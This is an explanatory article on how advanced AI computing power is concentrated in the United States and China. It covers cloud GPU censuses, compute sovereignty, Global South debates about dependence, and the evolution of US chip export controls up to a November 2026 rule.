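# The global AI divide: the concentration of AI capability in a few countries

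## How AI capability is spread between countries

The global AI divide is the gap between the few countries whose companies build and run advanced artificial intelligence and the many countries that use what those companies make. Researchers measure it mostly in compute, the computing power that AI systems need, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use compute for training, which builds a model from data and ties up hundreds or thousands of linked chips at a time, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. The usual AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia designs most of those in AI data centres. Google has an alternative, the TPU, and the Chinese company Huawei has its Ascend line.

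At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the notable models in a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The database includes only selected models, so these totals are a useful guide to the top of the field but a poor guide to smaller models. China is a distant second in AI revenue. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

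Governments can regulate AI by controlling the chips and data centres it needs, an approach called compute governance. Data centres draw megawatts of power and stay in one place, so they are easier to control than code and data, which can cross a border in seconds. A government could, for instance, require a data centre to check that a developer is complying with the law before a training run starts. Such a rule is easiest to enforce in the government's own territory, so the location of the chips is a political question.

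### The Compute North study

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map this hardware worldwide. It covers only the public cloud, meaning computing that a company rents out on demand to any customer. This leaves out companies' private clusters and government-funded scientific supercomputers, but much frontier development runs on the big clouds, and academics and small firms can rent there too.

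In October 2023 the researchers went through the websites and customer interfaces of six hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on a very large scale. Three were from the United States (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three from China (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). The researchers listed every cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres in one area, and noted which of five Nvidia GPU types customers could rent there. They found three types, the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2023, which was then the strongest chip for training. They did not find the A800 or H800 in any region. Nvidia had brought out those two chips for China to get around US export restrictions. The researchers used interviews with ten experts, three of them from the cloud companies, to help check and explain the results.

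The census found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. Adding up the study's country figures by each country's best chip gives the following picture (one region can offer several types):

| Countries | GPU regions | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| 15 others with chips suited to training | 36 | 1 | 21 | 29 |
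| 13 with only older chips | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the 15 countries with A100 or H100 chips in their public cloud regions the Compute North. These include the United States, China, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and the Netherlands. The Netherlands had the only H100 region outside the United States. One region was enough to qualify, and ten of the 15 countries had only a single A100 region. The Compute South is the 13 countries with nothing newer than a V100, a chip that is slow for training but adequate for inference. It includes Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. Switzerland is its only member outside the Global South, the political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania. The remaining countries, which have no AI chips in public cloud regions, make up the Compute Desert.

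The tiers differ in what a government could regulate. A Compute North country can intervene before a model exists. It could require that auditors certify the algorithms and training data before a local cloud region accepts a training job, and so influence what reaches the world market. A Compute South country can decide which finished systems may run in its data centres, but has little say over how developers make them. Countries in the Compute Desert receive AI services that are built and run abroad. Rich countries there can use diplomacy or pay for a state-owned cluster, while poor ones have few ways to use compute governance.

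India is an exception to Lehdonvirta and colleagues' claim that the Compute Desert contains all of the world's lower-middle-income and low-income countries. The World Bank classes India as lower-middle-income, but their own table lists an A100 region there, and elsewhere in the paper they name India as the one Compute North country from the Global South. The broader pattern still holds, although India is the most populous country in the world. According to World Bank figures for June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity, measured by electrical power, of co-location data centres (buildings where many companies rent space for their servers). Lower-middle-income countries had 5%, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

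### Why the chips are where they are

Export controls explain much of the census results for China. The United States barred sales of the H100 to China from its launch, Chinese cloud companies had bought some A100s before the rules took effect, and the V100 stayed legal. The census results closely match this history. One interviewee suspected that any newer chips entering China through unofficial channels went into private clusters, because a public cloud provider that advertised them would put its business with Nvidia at risk.

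Export controls cannot explain why Brazil or Thailand had only V100s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer two possible explanations. New chips may take time to spread from Nvidia's home market, where its distribution is strongest. Or the pattern may come from early demand. The first large group of companies training big models was American, so cloud providers put their best chips near them, and economies of scale favoured a few very large sites over many small ones. When demand grew elsewhere, developers could send their training jobs to American data centres with little loss of performance, so there was little reason to build locally.

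Inference, by contrast, is better done near users, because a voice assistant responds too slowly if its server is an ocean away, and moving data costs money. That would explain why V100s are more widely spread. Japan, Britain and France had as many A100 regions as V100 regions, possibly because all three have sizeable AI industries, some of whose data may face legal or political obstacles to leaving the country.

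The gap should narrow by itself if slow diffusion is the cause, but if the cause is early demand and economies of scale, it could last for decades, as regional specialisation has in other industries.

The census doesn't count chips, so it treats a region with a handful of A100s the same as one with tens of thousands. Cloud companies keep the quantities secret, and no interviewee would give a number, though interviewees broadly agreed that American regions probably held more of any given chip. The census also leaves out Google's TPUs, private clusters such as Meta's, and government machines. Finland therefore falls in the Compute Desert, although the town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has since adopted the method because it is cheap and transparent, but the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* identifies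 the lack of quantities as the method's main limitation.

### Counting computing power

China had more GPU regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but the ranking reverses when the amount of compute is measured. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records and domestic production data. Customs records are informative because chipmakers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of the world's supply has to be exported from there.

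China's share depends heavily on what is counted. It had 27% of the GPU regions in the 2023 census. Using Epoch AI's data, 何映辰 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, an article for a Taiwanese news site, that China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the same article.

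Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can fall short of the specified peak speed, so the unit may overstate the performance of some chips.

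Other counts show an American lead of roughly the same size. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that three of the roughly 60 very large AI data centres Epoch AI listed in July 2026, running or under construction, were in China. A New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald in 2025 reports that one AI institute at Harvard University has more computing power than all the African-owned facilities in Africa combined.

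Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Including smaller owners, US companies control about 80%, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in the New York Times.

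The 5% for China is compatible with the 10% above because the two figures come from different methods and dates. The ownership count also leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Companies can also use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, which Epoch AI credits to the cloud companies that supply it.

### Territory, operator and chip maker

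A country can have data centres on its soil and own none of them. Compute sovereignty is the degree to which a country controls the computing its AI depends on. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a 2025 follow-up paper by the Oxford team of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, assesses it on three levels: how much AI compute is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chipmakers. A country can do well on one level and badly on another, and which level matters most depends on what its government wants.

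The new census added three European cloud companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the original six. Compute looks fairly spread out by territory. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine providers had 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries at the end of 2024, and 24 of those countries had chips fit for training. The United States hosted 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

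The number of countries with training-grade chips rose from 17 to 24 in about a year, but the later count covered more providers, so the comparison is loose. In South America, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a V100 region in 2023, but by the end of 2024 Brazil was the only country on the continent with any AI region. Given that the American share of computing power is also rising, both explanations probably hold, in that more countries get a first batch of good chips over time while most new capacity still goes where the large sites already are.

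American companies ran 87 of the same 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to the NZ Herald article. The often repeated claim that the United States and China have more than 90% of the world's AI data centres comes from this article, which says that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. In the census, the two countries' companies ran 126 of the 132 regions, or 95%, but only 48 regions, or 36%, were in the two countries, so the 90% figure is far too high as a measure of location.

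Even as a measure of who operates the regions, the figure has limits. It covers nine providers with roughly 70% of the global market, all of them American, Chinese or European, so it excludes Japanese, Indian and Saudi cloud companies, however large. It also counts every region equally, whatever its size. Still, the gap between the countries that host regions and those whose companies operate them is too big to be an artefact of the sample. American companies ran 63 regions abroad and Chinese companies 19. At least 21 of the 27 regions in the European Union had a non-European operator. The World Bank reaches a similar result from trade data, with the United States accounting for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

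Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford data, reports that American companies supply over 95% of the world's AI chips and that only the United States and China have any from domestic suppliers. Even Chinese cloud companies used Nvidia chips in all but three of their regions abroad. American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan, so the United States would also count as dependent under a test that included manufacturing. The Oxford team finds that the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign if the test is only whether they have data centres at home run by domestic operators.

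Throughout the AI supply chain, the country that hosts an activity can differ from the country whose companies own it. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records where each country has a position. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activities it hosts. Liu and Turobov warn that neither owning nor hosting an activity is enough to show that the government controls it.

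### Foreign operators and foreign law

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence so far on how much of the computing outside the United States has an American operator. The researchers searched for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds in 193 countries with an AI search tool and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth some $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Since few projects publish their chip numbers, they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

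American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the investment value, so they tend to run the more expensive ones. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, their shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 8% of projects and 5% of value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little. Domestic operators, excluding American and Chinese companies, accounted for only 10% of projects and 11% of value. American operators are common across the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East, while Chinese operators cluster in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal.

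Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. The American share of value could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The lower end is more plausible because the researchers began with a list of well-known cloud companies, ten of them American and only four from outside the United States and China, and such a search would tend to miss small local operators. The result also includes projects that were only planned in 2024, some of which may never open.

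An operator's nationality has legal consequences because international law lets a state regulate both what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and what its own citizens and companies do anywhere (the nationality principle). A data centre in France with an American operator therefore comes under both French and American law.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 applies the nationality principle by allowing American law-enforcement agencies to demand data that an American company holds, whatever country the server is in. The agency can make its demand to the company in the US, where courts can punish a refusal. Ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute* recounts that in June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee to keep data from the US authorities, even data stored in France under an offer marketed as sovereign. China has comparable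 powers over its own companies, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues think its National Intelligence Law may apply abroad in the same way.

These laws concern access to data. Using operators to govern the computing itself is so far a proposal. Richardson and colleagues point out that an operator could record how customers use its chips, check whether AI developers keep their commitments, and enforce rules against those who do not. If an operator's home government imposed these duties, it would gain influence over chips already installed abroad, which controls on new exports cannot affect.

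It would be less certain of also gaining control, because the host country has a claim to the same data centre, and the country whose citizens' data is stored there may have one too. The outcome depends on each government's power to enforce its claim, existing treaties, and how far the company cooperates.

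## Three views of whether the concentration is a problem

People who accept these figures still disagree about whether the concentration is a problem. The US government and some leading American AI companies want the United States and its allies to keep their lead. Many officials and scholars in the Global South think the harm comes from depending on technology that someone else controls. Development economists tend to think that who builds AI matters much less than who can put it to use. Some writers hold parts of more than one view.

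### Keeping the American lead

The security argument starts from the idea that advanced AI brings military power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a well-known version in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Amodei thought that lead might last, because AI can help build better AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so he also has a commercial interest in export controls.

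An earlier Amodei essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, restrict its adversaries' access, and share the benefits of powerful AI with a growing group of countries in return for their support.

US policy combines restriction and supply in much the same way. The government's AI Action Plan calls for exporting the full American AI "stack", from chips to applications, to partners abroad (Munga, 2026, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, described both aims in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business and to prevent anyone from using sensitive technology against US security. Jacob Helberg, the US under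 secretary for economic affairs, has spoken of "aligned partners" building the AI ecosystem together.

The offer also has a commercial purpose. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the US Senate in 2025 that America must win a race to spread its technology as well as a race to invent it. Munga thinks Washington is neglecting the race to spread it. The leading American models are mostly closed, so customers must use them on the provider's servers and pay for each use, while many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, adds that the American pursuit of dominance has made governments in the Global South wary. If both are right, having the most advanced models won't by itself keep other countries using American technology.

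A separate argument for concentration is that it makes safety regulation easier, because regulators have fewer developers to inspect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that regulators can detect, count and withhold compute, and that very few companies make the chips. A government could therefore use compute to see who is developing powerful systems, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce restrictions on reckless ones.

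Any small group of owners would be as easy to inspect, so this argument doesn't favor American leadership in particular. It is weaker when the owners are rivals, because rules that bind American labs don't bind Chinese ones. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them by controlling training.

Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that naive or badly designed compute governance could centralise power and harm privacy and the economy, and they propose guardrails against these risks. A government that can deny chips to a reckless developer can also deny them to a commercial competitor or a country it wants to pressure. Some of the governance tools also need basic research before anyone could use them.

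Other critics question who would write the rules. A June 2026 commentary in the Kenyan newspaper The Star objects that wealthy powers and large corporations discuss AI standards in exclusive forums, although AI will affect every society. *From Divide to Delivery*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about frameworks drafted in Washington, Brussels and Beijing. Rules are easier to enforce when few actors are involved, but they can still be unfair to people outside the group.

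### Dependence as the harm

Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the problem is that most of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. This involves several losses, and they don't all have the same remedy.

One view concerns bargaining power. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* borrows a test from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in which a government has leverage when the other side would lose too much by walking away. Taiwan has leverage through advanced chipmaking, and the European Union through access to its market. A country that rents all its AI from foreign suppliers and provides nothing they need has very little. Many national AI projects also do poorly on this test, because a capability that lots of other countries have adds no bargaining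 power. A state-funded language model that is slightly worse than a free one may be useful at home, but it won't lead foreign suppliers to change their terms.

Countries without training-grade compute also have weaker regulatory reach, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues argued. They lose influence over what models contain, too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Dokdo islands, which South Korea regards as its own. OpenAI's GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed with Japan, and the answer spurred South Korean efforts to build national models. But governments that want a model to repeat their position don't always want a more accurate one, and *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) warns that sovereign systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism.

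The argument also has an economic version. Poor countries could once grow by specialising in what they had, such as cheap labour or natural resources. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* argues that AI shifts the advantage to data, digital infrastructure and algorithms, which a few dominant economies already have, and that the shift may be irreversible. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, similarly argues that if AI transforms growth in rich countries, the export-led model would probably stop working, and the gains would go to whoever owned the machines. But Proenca's advice is to help firms in poor countries acquire AI-enhanced machines, which is very different from telling governments to train frontier models.

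Some scholars treat the gap as an injustice. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue that closing the gap is a legal duty of international cooperation under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. They would judge any arrangement by who gets the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a say in standards, and whether it builds local capacity. However, the United States signed the covenant but never ratified it, so the duty does not bind the country with most of the compute.

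Effoduh and colleagues also report the charge of digital colonialism, citing a 2019 article by the sociologist Michael Kwet. The charge is that firms from rich countries extract data and resources from the Global South and leave little behind, as colonial powers did with raw materials. The commentary in The Star raises the same concern, saying that countries do not want to be "mere consumers" of foreign technology or suppliers of raw data.

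The charge of colonialism combines two claims, that the concentration harms some countries and that colonialism caused it. Economies of scale and early American demand could explain much of the concentration without any colonial motive, although a defender of the charge could reply that colonial history helped determine which countries were rich enough to provide that demand. The concentration could be harmful even if colonialism didn't cause it. The harm depends on how much value leaves a country and how much comes back, which researchers could in principle measure.

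Yew and colleagues use oil to illustrate the parallel. In the 20th century, American and British companies obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East and so gained control that the host states had given up. They concede the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to take a resource, whereas AI companies come to supply one. But they think the role of supplier can hide what AI companies extract in return.

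### How to reduce dependence

People who agree that dependence is harmful disagree about what to do. The most direct response is to build national capacity. Canada has a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, Brazil and the European Union want their own AI stacks, and African governments included sovereign computing in a joint declaration on AI. Export controls have strengthened the demand for national capacity. Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, observe that governments learned from the controls how a supplier could cut them off.

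However, the equipment usually comes from the same suppliers. Companies including Nvidia now market "sovereign" AI factories, clouds and language models, and Yew and colleagues fear that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means. A country that fills a national data centre with American chips can do its computing at home but still depends on the chip maker.

National projects also give up economies of scale. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a "fragmentation doom loop" in which each country that builds its own stack makes the global market smaller and the next stack more expensive. Small countries suffer most because they can't recreate that scale at home.

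Countries can pool resources to try to keep the advantages of scale. *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*, an article on the site of the vaccine alliance Gavi, calls on low- and middle-income countries to develop shared AI infrastructure, and DT Next's *Two speed AI* proposes CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. The *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda wrote for a forum of 108 countries, recommends that small states combine their demand and their talent. Pooling lowers the cost for each member, but the members still have to agree on who hosts the machines and who uses them first.

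Tanner and colleagues argue that almost no country can build a complete national stack, because no country has its own supply of all the minerals, energy, chips, networks, data and skilled people that AI relies on. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each layer, acts where it realistically can, and uses several suppliers. It also writes technical standards and purchasing rules that let it move its data and software between providers. A paper by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain recommends much the same under the name "strategic interdependence", according to Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026).

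Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC all donate to Brookings, and they would gain if governments kept buying from abroad. The study discloses the donations and says they had no influence. A bigger weakness is that spreading purchases only works where there are alternatives. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) finds that China, India and the Gulf states are giving the Global South more choice. That helps with models and cloud services, but much less with chips, nearly all of which American companies design.

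International bodies could also provide capability directly. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a global AI fund that would use money and in-kind contributions to give poorer countries access to computing, data and training. CSIS wants the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to treat AI infrastructure as a core part of what they finance.

China has its own proposal, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its 29 founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, and it will be based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South and warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) lists his pledges: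 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

Both reports come from Chinese state media, and the pledges are modest, with a thousand training places a year for the whole developing world and no advanced chips. WAICO also has a geopolitical purpose. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, calls it a rival body and reads Xi's speech as partly a criticism of US export controls. A member that relied heavily on WAICO could end up depending on China instead of the United States.

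### Using AI rather than building it

Development economists object above all to the cost of building AI. David Grigorian argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026) that many governments already have too much debt to pay for an AI industrial policy and often measure its full budget cost poorly. They can still improve governance and create conditions in which businesses use existing AI.

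The World Bank warns that generous incentives to attract foreign builders, such as a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud and data centre companies, can leave the public bearing much of the risk while the companies keep much of the return. Countries that compete for the same investment have to keep raising their offers.

The World Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later build their own frontier models. Each step needs more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before. The Bank expects most developing countries to benefit most from adapting. In its view, concentration helps with this because a few companies have already spent billions on tools that others can customise. It also accepts that concentration creates a risk of dependence and may produce tools that suit poor countries badly.

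Its main example of adaptation is "small AI", which the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. Such a tool might give farmers a weather forecast by text message, help a clinic screen patients, or help a teacher prepare lessons. It can work over a voice call on a basic phone where electricity and internet access are unreliable. A national training cluster would not fix any of the main obstacles countries face, which the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* identifies as shortages of power, connectivity, skills, organised data and capable institutions.

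Some people who worry about dependence accept much of this. In *AI can speed up development of Global South* (China Daily, 2026), the Chinese scholars Xu Xiujun and Jiang Tianjiao say that developing countries need not build advanced models from scratch, but that governments without sound AI policies risk long-term dependence on foreign suppliers. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a Shanghai conference that countries should seize AI's opportunities before they regulate it (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

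The case for small AI is weakened by its reliance on others to keep making the models available. The World Bank acknowledges that today's favourable conditions may not last, and in its data the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If that continued, models already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind the newest ones. This may hardly matter for a crop forecast, but it would matter a great deal for firms whose foreign rivals use the newest systems.

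### The two questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about how much export controls harm other countries and what the controls achieve. If the case for American leadership is right, the controls should hold Chinese labs back enough to matter for security, while friendly countries still get the chips they want with little delay. If dependence is the main harm, we should see countries that are nobody's adversary also facing delays, conditions and refusals, and responding by turning to Chinese suppliers or building for themselves. If the case for small AI is right, most poor countries will barely notice the controls, because the tools they need don't run on restricted chips.

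The other question is whether access is enough without control. If supporters of American leadership are right, service should be reliable, because suppliers want customers and the US government wants American technology to spread. If those who fear dependence are right, suppliers or their governments will threaten to cut off access, and users with no substitute will give way. If the World Bank is right, the gains from AI will follow electricity, skills and local data, so a country with good foundations and no AI data centres should do better than one with a large cluster and poor foundations.

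A low number of cut-offs would not settle this second question. As Tech Policy Press points out, leverage weakens with use because the other side starts looking for a way around it, so the strongest leverage tends to be the kind governments rarely use.

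## What US chip export controls do to other countries

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. The United States requires one for many AI chips that never pass through America, because it claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, software or tools. Nvidia's chips are therefore subject to US rules even when they go straight from Taiwan to another Asian country. The United States first used this power to restrict China's access to AI chips in 2022, and has since applied it to a growing number of countries that are not its adversaries.

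### From China to a wider group of countries

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, and some of the machines that make such chips, to China. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) feared that China's military and intelligence services would use AI to plan operations faster, design weapons and monitor citizens.

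In October 2023 BIS changed the technical limits to cover more chips and extended the controls to other countries it considered a concern, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also began to require a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, but Chinese companies could still rent computing time in other companies' data centres abroad.

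Fortune (2023) reported that about a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue had come from China and the other affected places. Nvidia still expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the lost sales. Chips were scarce, so other buyers wanted the ones that couldn't go to China.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could still buy chips almost freely. China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo remained barred. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and most of the Global South.

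The rule measured the middle tier's limits in "total processing performance" (TPP). This score multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the rule, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND used the same score per H100 and put the country cap at roughly 50,000 H100s.

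| Limit in a middle-tier country | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences for the whole country, total for 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One approved local company, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved local company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The United States could as much as double a country's cap if its government gave security assurances. Approved companies had a separate allowance on top of the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set that allowance to keep their clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

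Most poor countries were unlikely to buy anywhere near the cap of 50,000 H100s. The rule mattered more to countries with big plans, and it affected which companies would build there. A large cloud company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could get a single approval for all its sites. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power within those 19 countries and put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from a middle-tier country needed a separate approval for each country.

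In the same discussion, Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, doubted that a small cloud company in Nepal would get through the process or that it should be building an AI data centre. He thought the rule might make some governments reconsider spending billions on computing instead of health or education.

Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, so the caps never took effect. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

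### Selling older chips to China

Meanwhile, US policy on China itself changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within US export limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the US began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025.

In August 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China again in return for 15% of the revenue, a timeline in Caixin's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production for Chinese Market on Strong Demand* (2026) shows. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief said later that month that the government had published no regulation to that effect. By then Beijing was the obstacle to sales. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over security concerns about the H20, and China later restricted imports of the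 chip.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of each sale (Liu and Zhang, *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China*, 2025). Supporters of the plan wanted American competition to weaken Huawei in its home market. Within days one of them, the White House AI adviser David Sacks, said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). McGuire, by contrast, argues in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. If Huawei can't make enough good chips, every H200 sold gives China computing power it would otherwise lack, but if it can, withholding the H200 mostly gives Huawei more customers.

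A rule in the Federal Register (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS used to presume denial of licences to export such chips to China, and now considers them case by case. The chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer chips. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do, and the seller must show that the exports won't delay any order in the United States. The easier treatment covers only shipments from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

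Few if any sales seem to have followed. A US official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), although Washington had licensed small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation* (2026) reported in March that Beijing had also approved sales, but in May Nvidia was still unsure whether they would happen, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026). secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the company's forecast of 17 November assumes no revenue from data centre computing chip sales to China.

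### The rule of November 2026

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 extended licence requirements to countries that had never needed licences in practice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two new requirements. The first covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale. The second covers chips for a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

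"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which is small for an AI data centre. Epoch AI's production estimates imply that the average chip Nvidia makes in 2026 is equivalent to nearly four H100s, so about 200 of these newer chips would be enough, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

Suppose a Malaysian company and an American company each order 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence, even if the data centre will serve only Malaysian hospitals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse the licence or attach conditions, and the project has to wait for its decision. If the American company qualifies for an exemption, it can have its chips as soon as the supplier can deliver them. A French or Japanese company would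 be in the same position as the Malaysian one, because the exemption requires a US headquarters. Under the Diffusion Rule, big French and Japanese cloud companies could have applied for the same worldwide approval as American ones.

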